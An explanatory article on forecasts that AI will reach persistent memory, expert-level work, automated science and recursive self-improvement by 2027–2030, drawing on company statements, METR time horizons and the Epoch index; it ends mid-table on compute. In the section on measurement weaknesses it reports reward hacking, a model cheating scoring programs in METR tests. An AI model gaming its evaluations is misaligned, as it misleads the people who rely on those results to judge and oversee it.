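# AI capability milestones projected for 2027 to 2030: persistent memory, expert-level work, automated science and self-improvement

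## What is predicted, by whom, and what the terms mean

Since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, individual researchers and forecasting groups have published dates by which they expect AI systems to reach certain levels of ability, and many of those dates fall between 2027 and 2030. Most of these predictions concern one of four milestones: persistent memory, expert-level work, automated science and self-improvement.

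Persistent memory means that a system keeps what it learns on the job and improves as a result. Today's models mostly lack this. Their internal parameters stay fixed after training, so they can get new information only from the text in front of them (the context window) and any notes the surrounding software has saved. Expert-level work means doing the tasks of an engineer, a lawyer or a physician as well as a good member of the profession does. Autonomous science means carrying research from a question to a checked result without a person directing each step. Self-improving systems do AI research well enough to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

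AI research is a science and a kind of expert work, so a system that improves itself would need much of the other three abilities. This is one reason why people make more dated predictions about self-improvement than about the other three, and argue about it more.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. A harness is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model.

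Forecasters usually state a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2028 still gives a 50% chance that it happens later or never. Many forecasts are also conditional on an assumption, such as that no government or company deliberately slows development.

A capability can also exist in a laboratory long before anyone outside can use it. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, whose research system proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system ran on an Anthropic model that the public cannot buy. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google planned to give its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity experts before any wider release. So "AI can do this" may mean that a system in one laboratory can do it, that customers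 can pay for it, or that ordinary firms have taken it up, and these stages may be years apart. The companies' dates for self-improvement nearly always refer to what exists inside the laboratory.

### From research intern to full self-improvement

Several labels are in use for stages of automated AI research. In rough order of difficulty they run as follows.

- A research intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The term and the definition are OpenAI's.
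- An automated coder does all of an AI company's programming. People still decide what to build and which experiments are worth running.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) adds research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sets the bar by a choice: the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.
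- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), also the AI Futures Project's term, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design, train and test their own successors with no human contribution, and that the successors can do the same.

The stages may arrive out of order. A system might build its own successor while still mediocre at legal work, in which case the last stage would arrive before TED-AI. A company's move from one stage to the next is also unlikely to come with a clear signal. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued early in 2026 that the automation of AI research was unlikely to happen as a single event and had, in an important sense, already started.

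### Google: agreement on the facts, disagreement on the word

Two remarks from Google in October 2026 seem at first to conflict, and they show how much depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Co-founder Sergey Brin, discussing the new model Gemini 4 Argon, said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" because researchers and the model now worked together on the next version. Later that month, chief executive Sundar Pichai said, "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI." Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* presents the two remarks side by side.

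Brin and Pichai disagree little, if at all, about what is happening, but they use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. In the interview that Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* summarises, Pichai also spoke of "RSI loops" in which agents and researchers build models together, which is the arrangement Brin described. Brin applies the term to AI that contributes to its successor, so by his usage RSI began in 2026. Pichai keeps its "end state" for the point at which people drop out of the work, and he gives no date for that. The looser sense was already current at Google. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian report on a September interview with Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, explains that RSI can mean models that help researchers write code, design experiments and judge results, and doesn't require a model to rewrite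 its own code or parameters.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon gives figures on this arrangement that support Pichai's caution. According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but people had to correct about 88% of changes in September. After 1 April 2026, an internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. The difference is not statistically significant, and DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. Its assessment rested on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, a narrow base for either a positive or a negative finding.

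Neither Brin nor Pichai named a year for full self-improvement. Pichai said on Alphabet's 28 October earnings call that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* reports that the company promised rapid improvement and attributed it to recursive self-improvement (RSI).

The same ambiguity affects a more dramatic forecast from that month. The firm Gladstone AI interviewed researchers at several laboratories, and most of them expected RSI within 3 to 12 months. According to the Hindustan Times, RSI would "emerge" in that period, but according to the Russian account it would begin in its full form, which is a different forecast. A researcher who uses the term as Brin does could give the earlier date while agreeing with Pichai on every fact.

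### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI has published the most specific dates. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced them on a livestream in autumn 2025: systems able to do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a March 2026 article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, says the intern-level system was to handle tasks that take a person a few days, and the 2028 system was to consist of many agents working together, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center".

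On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first target met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that, "according to our measurements", the company had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI did not specify what success rate would count as meeting the target, so outsiders cannot check the declaration. Its published usage data show that by mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to an automated classifier, itself an agent, success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

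The need for steering is compatible with the definition of an intern, but it shows how little the first stage requires. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the present system to an execution layer around human researchers, and rightly warns that the ratio of 3.1 measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The intervention figure also concerns tasks of a few hours, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days.

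OpenAI has a target for March 2028 but no published method. It says that it is "making strong progress" but gives no probability. The criterion for success is also less settled than the date. OpenAI writes of an automated AI researcher working under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, which would put it close to a SAR. The two descriptions are compatible if supervision means approving an agenda that the system has proposed, but a capable assistant following a human agenda would rank far lower. March 2028 is also not OpenAI's date for "full RSI", which it treats as further off and does not yet know how to reach safely. Readers can easily miss this distinction. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noticed that OpenAI's post did not spell out the abbreviation, and Willison (2026) suspected that RSI had become the company's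 "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the older and equally vague name for the industry's goal).

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic had already made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, runs in millions of copies, and thinks at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In terms of the stages above, it is at least TED-AI.

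In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to turn the forecast into something that events could refute. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he inferred three abilities from Amodei's description:

- automating AI research and development fully or almost fully;
- doing the same for the remote part of scientific research at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields;
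- automating the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

If AI systems obviously lack any of these at the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic's own probability is unclear, because "we expect" suggests more than half, but other statements by Amodei say only that it "could" happen. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic's probability was about 50%.

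His main argument extrapolated a trend in time horizons estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The trend gave a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, too short for a country of geniuses. Progress has since been faster than that, with Clark citing roughly twelve hours by May 2026, but it has not clearly been fast enough for the forecast. Working backwards from March 2027, Greenblatt calculated that AI should complete most engineering tasks that take decent engineers many months by September 2026, and should have automated research engineering by December. OpenAI's intervention rates for January to July were far from that level. However, those rates come from OpenAI, while the forecast is Anthropic's, and the intermediate dates are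 Greenblatt's reconstruction.

Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Greenblatt believed this had not happened, though he called the situation complicated and thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of useful output.

Anthropic's later statements are more cautious. In June 2026, the company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks, if the trend holds. This forecast is conditional, openly extends a measured trend, and sets a far lower bar than powerful AI. In *2027*, the pseudonymous blogger The Random Archivist relays another passage, from Anthropic's safety planning. There the company considers it plausible that AI systems could take over all the work of leading research groups, in AI among other fields, "or dramatically accelerate" it, perhaps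 already in early 2027. Commentators tend to state such forecasts more strongly. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23* claimed that Anthropic is "on track to fully automate AI R&D" as soon as early 2027, omitting both "plausible" and "or dramatically accelerate".

### Jack Clark's odds

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the only company insider here to give explicit probabilities for the event. In his May 2026 newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at "60%+". He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave a 30% chance for 2027. If that means by the end of 2027, and if the additional 30 percentage points are spread evenly over 2028, his median was around the end of August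 2028.

Clark (2026) collected many benchmarks, each of which he admits is flawed, and trusted the direction they share. He calls the result a "mosaic". One benchmark is SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software faults, where scores rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Another is an internal Anthropic exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model, where the mean speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. To get from these results to his forecast, Clark relies on his judgement that most AI research is unglamorous engineering (scaling, debugging, adjusting parameters) and that models already do this well.

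Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, objected to that step. He expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but he doubts that the same trends lead to research taste or to a long-term agenda that joins a series of breakthroughs. Bradley and Clark disagree about whether success on short tasks with clear scores predicts success at choosing the tasks, so agreeing on a definition would not settle their disagreement as it would the one between Brin and Pichai.

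In October 2026 Clark wrote, "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027." He had previously thought 2028 more likely. He changed his mind because of AI results in mathematics that seemed creative to him and a new test of research taste, TasteVal, on which the best model beat the human baseline. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) points out that the test covers designing and interpreting experiments but not choosing the problem, which is much of what Bradley had in mind. Clark gave no new percentage, so he could mean that 2027 has overtaken 2028 as the most likely single year, or that he now gives 2027 better than even odds. He is also predicting only that full RSI will become possible, and a company might have such a system but decline to let it run unsupervised.

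### Interests and inside knowledge

All of these speakers gain if people believe them. The Information's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* describes the financial incentive in its title. If record capital spending is a bet on self-improvement, a company that wants investors to accept the spending needs them to expect self-improvement. OpenAI set its own target and judged its own result. Clark assesses the models of a company he co-founded, partly with that company's own test.

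AI companies can also have reason to understate their progress, especially if they fear laws like the ban on self-improving AI that US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill for in September 2026. DeepMind, which rates the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now, is also an interested party.

Insiders see new capabilities before the public does. In *Sundar Pichai*, Kantrowitz quotes the Google chief as saying that a company at the frontier gets "an earlier look into the emerging capabilities". Brin said that by the time the public saw his October discussion, Google would be a couple of models further on. Only OpenAI could count how often its researchers had to step in and correct an agent, and it published the number although it was unflattering. This evidence deserves more weight than the companies' predicted dates, because none of the companies has shown that it has a better method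 than outsiders for turning what it sees into a date. Clark's May forecast did not rest on private knowledge, since he wrote that he had reached it from "all the publicly available information".

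## How progress is measured and extended into the future

Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone requires a measure that has tracked ability for several years and some reason to expect its growth to continue. Ordinary test scores work poorly because models soon come close to full marks on any benchmark, which is called saturation, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of reading comprehension, where language models had passed the human score by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Nobody could have extrapolated those scores to 2026, because they had no room left to rise.

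Two measures avoid the problem of benchmark saturation, and dated forecasts rely heavily on both. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, which has no upper limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so new tests can take over as old ones saturate.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using a success rate of 50%. In a blog post with the same title, METR (2025) reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The post suggested that this is because agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

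The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, runs as follows.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite joined three sets in order to span a wide range of difficulty, from 66 fragments of programming work lasting 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems on which a human expert gets eight hours to make progress. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. It must also hang together as one piece of work: a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.
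2. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it falls back on expert estimates or on the times of its own quality checkers.
3. The model attempts every task six times, inside a harness, with limits on its time and on the amount of text it may generate. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated and re-score them.
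4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those two success rates.

The curve is a logistic one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t the length of the task in human time, h the 50% horizon and b the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), so the larger b is, the fewer doublings it takes for a model to go from reliable success to near-certain failure.

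Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a small slope, b. METR (2026) lists its 50% horizon on the original suite as 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so b × log₂(289/27) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which makes b about 0.41. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, the model would finish a one-hour task about 71% of the time and an eight-hour task about 43% of the time. If each doubling had quartered the odds instead, a model with the same 50% horizon would have had an 80% horizon of almost two and a half hours.

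So the same model can be called a "five-hour" or a "half-hour" system, depending on how often the user will accept failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. This is consistent with the much longer horizons on METR's chart. The 50% and 80% horizons don't always move together from one model to the next. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025), a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, recorded METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Over the whole series, though, METR finds the two trends very similar.

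The curve fitted to Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR has good reason not to publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of faulty tasks could determine the result.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, by as much as ten times according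 to an estimate cited in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### The series to date and the update of November 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the early part of the series in round numbers, starting at about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT. The best source for Claude Opus 4.6 is *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra of METR, which reports the estimate with its very wide margin. METR then tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the upper edge of what the suite could measure, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). The latest figure, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

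| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
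| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | | Faster, Please! |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | | Faisal |

The rows come from more than one version of the measurement. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and increases the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the measured time horizon rose from 4.8 to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and from 2.3 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

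A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR's time horizons, plotted against model release dates, come close to a straight line, but its slope depends on the starting year. Over the full series since 2019, METR calculates a doubling time of 196 days, close to the seven months it first announced in 2025. For models released since 2023 the figure is 131 days, and for those released since 2024 it is 89. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

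The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task suite and is 131 days on the new one. The sets of models measured on the two suites overlap but aren't identical, and METR attributes the change to new estimates for individual models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, though no model had become more capable. METR considers the new suite better overall and thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

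Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the METR team added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some requiring judgement, on which models still fell short of people. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold rise each year.

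The doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued through 2026, with no clear sign of speeding up or slowing down. It is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024 and faster than the 131 days for models since 2023. This comparison is loose because the fits may not cover the same span of releases, but it is fairer than the one in both press accounts. They use a doubling time of four months, which they attribute to METR's original chart, but the figure METR published with that chart was seven months.

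### Where the measurement is weak

Lee explains that METR estimates a model's time horizon by bracketing its ability between tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few to mark the upper end. The interval for its time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 3.6 doublings, or thirteen months of progress at the recent pace. METR therefore couldn't tell from this measurement whether the model was on trend or just over half a year ahead or behind. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warned on its tracker that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

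METR's figures for task length are also least reliable for long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. The November suite eases the shortage of hard tasks, but it probably does little to improve the timing data, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

The best available estimate of how much errors in the human times matter comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026). METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic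 error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them up or down by a factor of 2.3.

If every task takes twice as long as METR believes, then every model's horizon doubles, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart shifts upwards without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but lacks the data to test it. Skilled people work faster, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easier ones, and progress would be even faster than the chart shows.

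A larger problem is reward hacking, in which a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to collect points without doing the work. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or roughly a year and a half of progress at recent rates. Neither extreme is obviously right. A customer would call a run that ends in cheating a failure because it produced no useful work, but it doesn't prove that the model would have failed if it had tried honestly. The problem may get worse if more capable models are better at finding flaws in scoring programs.

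Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace human knowledge workers. He objects that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. This weakens the estimated level of the horizon, but given ErnestScribbler's result, it probably doesn't overturn the trend. His objection to the tasks is more serious. He points out that METR acknowledges in its own paper that its tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and seldom punish a single mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole and not only on what an automatic test can check.

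The effect on projected dates depends on whether horizons on messy work are shorter by a fixed factor or grow more slowly. If horizons on real projects are a tenth of those on METR's tasks but grow equally fast, AI would reach any given horizon on real projects 3.3 doublings later. That is a delay of one year if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost two years if they double every seven. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels in other domains, which gives some support to the fixed factor. If messy work improves more slowly, as Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data, the delay keeps growing.

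### From 16 hours to a working year

The extrapolation itself takes one line of arithmetic. The time needed to get from one horizon to another is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between them:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / start)

This projection starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, based on the Mythos measurement. The horizon must double 3.4 times to reach a working month (167 hours) and about 7 times to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in about March 2027 and a working year in about April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, those dates would be about March 2028 and April 2030.

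| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a working month | 50% horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |

All six dates fall between 2027 and 2030, which partly explains why so many forecasts fall in the same period. Anthropic's conditional statement that AI could do tasks of several weeks in 2027 is close to what the two faster rows imply. The top row's date of spring 2028 also coincides with OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. But a well-defined software task that would take a newcomer a year is not equivalent to a year of research, where much of the work is finding out what the task should be.

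The starting point is uncertain because 16 hours was a lower bound. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's other test results that the true figure for Mythos was around 40 hours (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Starting from 40 hours would move every date in the table earlier, by about five months in the faster rows and nine months in the slowest.

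The result for GPT-6 Astra is a partial check on these rates. Starting from 16 hours in March, a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts about 51 hours in September, four months predicts 45 and seven months predicts 29. Astra's result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is nearer to the faster predictions. If the calculation restarts from 40 hours in September 2026, the faster rates still reach a working month in the spring of 2027 and a working year in the spring or summer of 2028. The slow rate reaches both about three months earlier than before. However, METR measured the two models on different suites, so the agreement is limited evidence for the faster rates.

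The figures above are for a 50% success rate, and few people would hand over a month's work at those odds. Naam reads METR's chart as showing a time horizon of about four hours for Mythos at an 80% success rate, two doublings below the 16-hour figure for 50%. At the fastest of the three rates, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in autumn 2027 and a working year in late 2028. At the slowest rate, it would reach a working month in spring 2029 and a working year in mid-2031.

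The calculation assumes above all that the doubling time stays constant. It also assumes that tasks of a month or a year differ from the tasks METR has already used only in length, so that the same curve applies, and that a program can still check success on them. Model results on the earlier suites could not test these last two assumptions, since the longest task there took about 30 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

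The ECI is calculated from published benchmark results, without the human timings METR uses to judge how hard a task is. Epoch gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing all these numbers together to fit the known results as closely as possible. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore inferred from which models do well on it. The curve that relates these numbers to benchmark results is S-shaped, like METR's. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks, and a more capable model should get more.

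This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and an intermediate one share an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one shares a hard benchmark with a new model, these overlaps put all three on one scale. According to Todd, the index combined 37 benchmarks in the spring of 2026.

Epoch set the index's scale by convention, assigning 130 points to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Todd notes that Anthropic assigned 130 to a later edition of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it built its own version of the index (AECI), so AECI scores don't line up with Epoch's.

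Epoch believes that a new and faster trend began in early 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch's estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The higher figure doesn't prove that progress has accelerated, because OpenAI's version may differ from Epoch's in more than the dates it covers.

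Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon came with a gain of about five ECI points. By this rough conversion, 14 points a year works out to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year works out to a doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's latest figure.

The agreement is encouraging but less independent than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models that make up METR's chart. A better test is whether a capability index can predict a horizon before METR publishes it. Todd tried this for Mythos with Anthropic's version. He expected about six hours at 80% and called the result a key thing to watch. Naam reads four hours from METR's chart, a third less than Todd expected, but the gap is only about two months of progress at the recent pace. An index can therefore be used to estimate roughly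 where a new model stands. Using it for models well beyond Mythos assumes that five points will still correspond to a doubling outside the observed range.

The index postpones saturation without abolishing it. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small difference in score stands for a large difference in ability: going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. At that level a few questions with wrong official answers can move a model by as much as a real advance would. Epoch has to keep adding harder benchmarks, and the ones it adds decide what the index measures. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent work, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the upper end. Mythos looked well ahead of trend on the first and roughly on trend on the second. (A reader replied beneath his post that both readings came from the same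 Anthropic data, so even this contrast is doubtful.)

### Why a straight line is not a law

Whether a trend looks straight depends on the scale. Claims that AI improves exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has such a unit. Each measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, and may distort it.

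METR's logarithmic axis gives the step from one minute to two the same height as the step from one month to two. The second step may require far more new ability than the first, or it may require less, because someone who can plan a month's work has already learned most of what a two-month project demands. The trend line is straight when tasks are measured by human working time, but it would bend if the same models were plotted against another reasonable measure. The line can still be useful for prediction, since a regularity can persist without anyone knowing its cause, but forecasters can't point to a known mechanism that would keep it straight.

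METR found that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date. METR didn't try to estimate a ceiling. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The exponential's good fit therefore doesn't rule out growth levelling off.

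Todd reports a common argument that the trend will bend upward. Once a system can plan and correct its own errors well enough for work lasting several weeks, the same skills should be enough for work lasting several months, so each doubling should come more easily than the last. A reader of his post replied that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a million-line project over several years. The reply seems strong when longer projects demand new kinds of judgement, but weaker when they only require more of the same work.

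*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to companies spending a growing share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. That share will be sizeable by the time growth slows, and a company can raise it from almost nothing only once. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown, but 2027 is still to come. Even assuming a slowdown, the post gives a median estimate of about three years to artificial general intelligence.

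Forecasts based on the trend have already missed in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. She raised her own median to 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week was roughly at the top of her range months before the year ended. Other forecasts were too high. A commenter in tdo's thread read the upward-bending curve in the *AI 2027* scenario as implying a four-hour horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025, when Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes. That forecast was too high by a factor of nine, but Mythos reached four hours less than half a year later.

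Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. That trend held for more than 50 years, which shows that exponential trends in technology can last for decades. But it depended on chip makers continuing to pay for each further doubling, and AI companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing the trend in METR's chart.

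## Computing power, money, energy and deliberate pauses

The usual explanation for the improvement in METR's chart is that companies keep training models with more computing power, or compute, and most projections to 2030 assume they will continue to. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that they think compute and investment help predict AI progress, because compute trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money.

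According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and extending that trend from 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. The effect of compute on ability is quite predictable when one company scales up a fixed training recipe. It is less predictable across many different models, where training compute explains a little under half of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

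### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI published its analysis, commissioned by Google DeepMind, in September 2025. It projected each input forward at its recent growth rate, then looked for anything that would stop that growth.

| Input | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5 times | about 10²⁹ FLOP |
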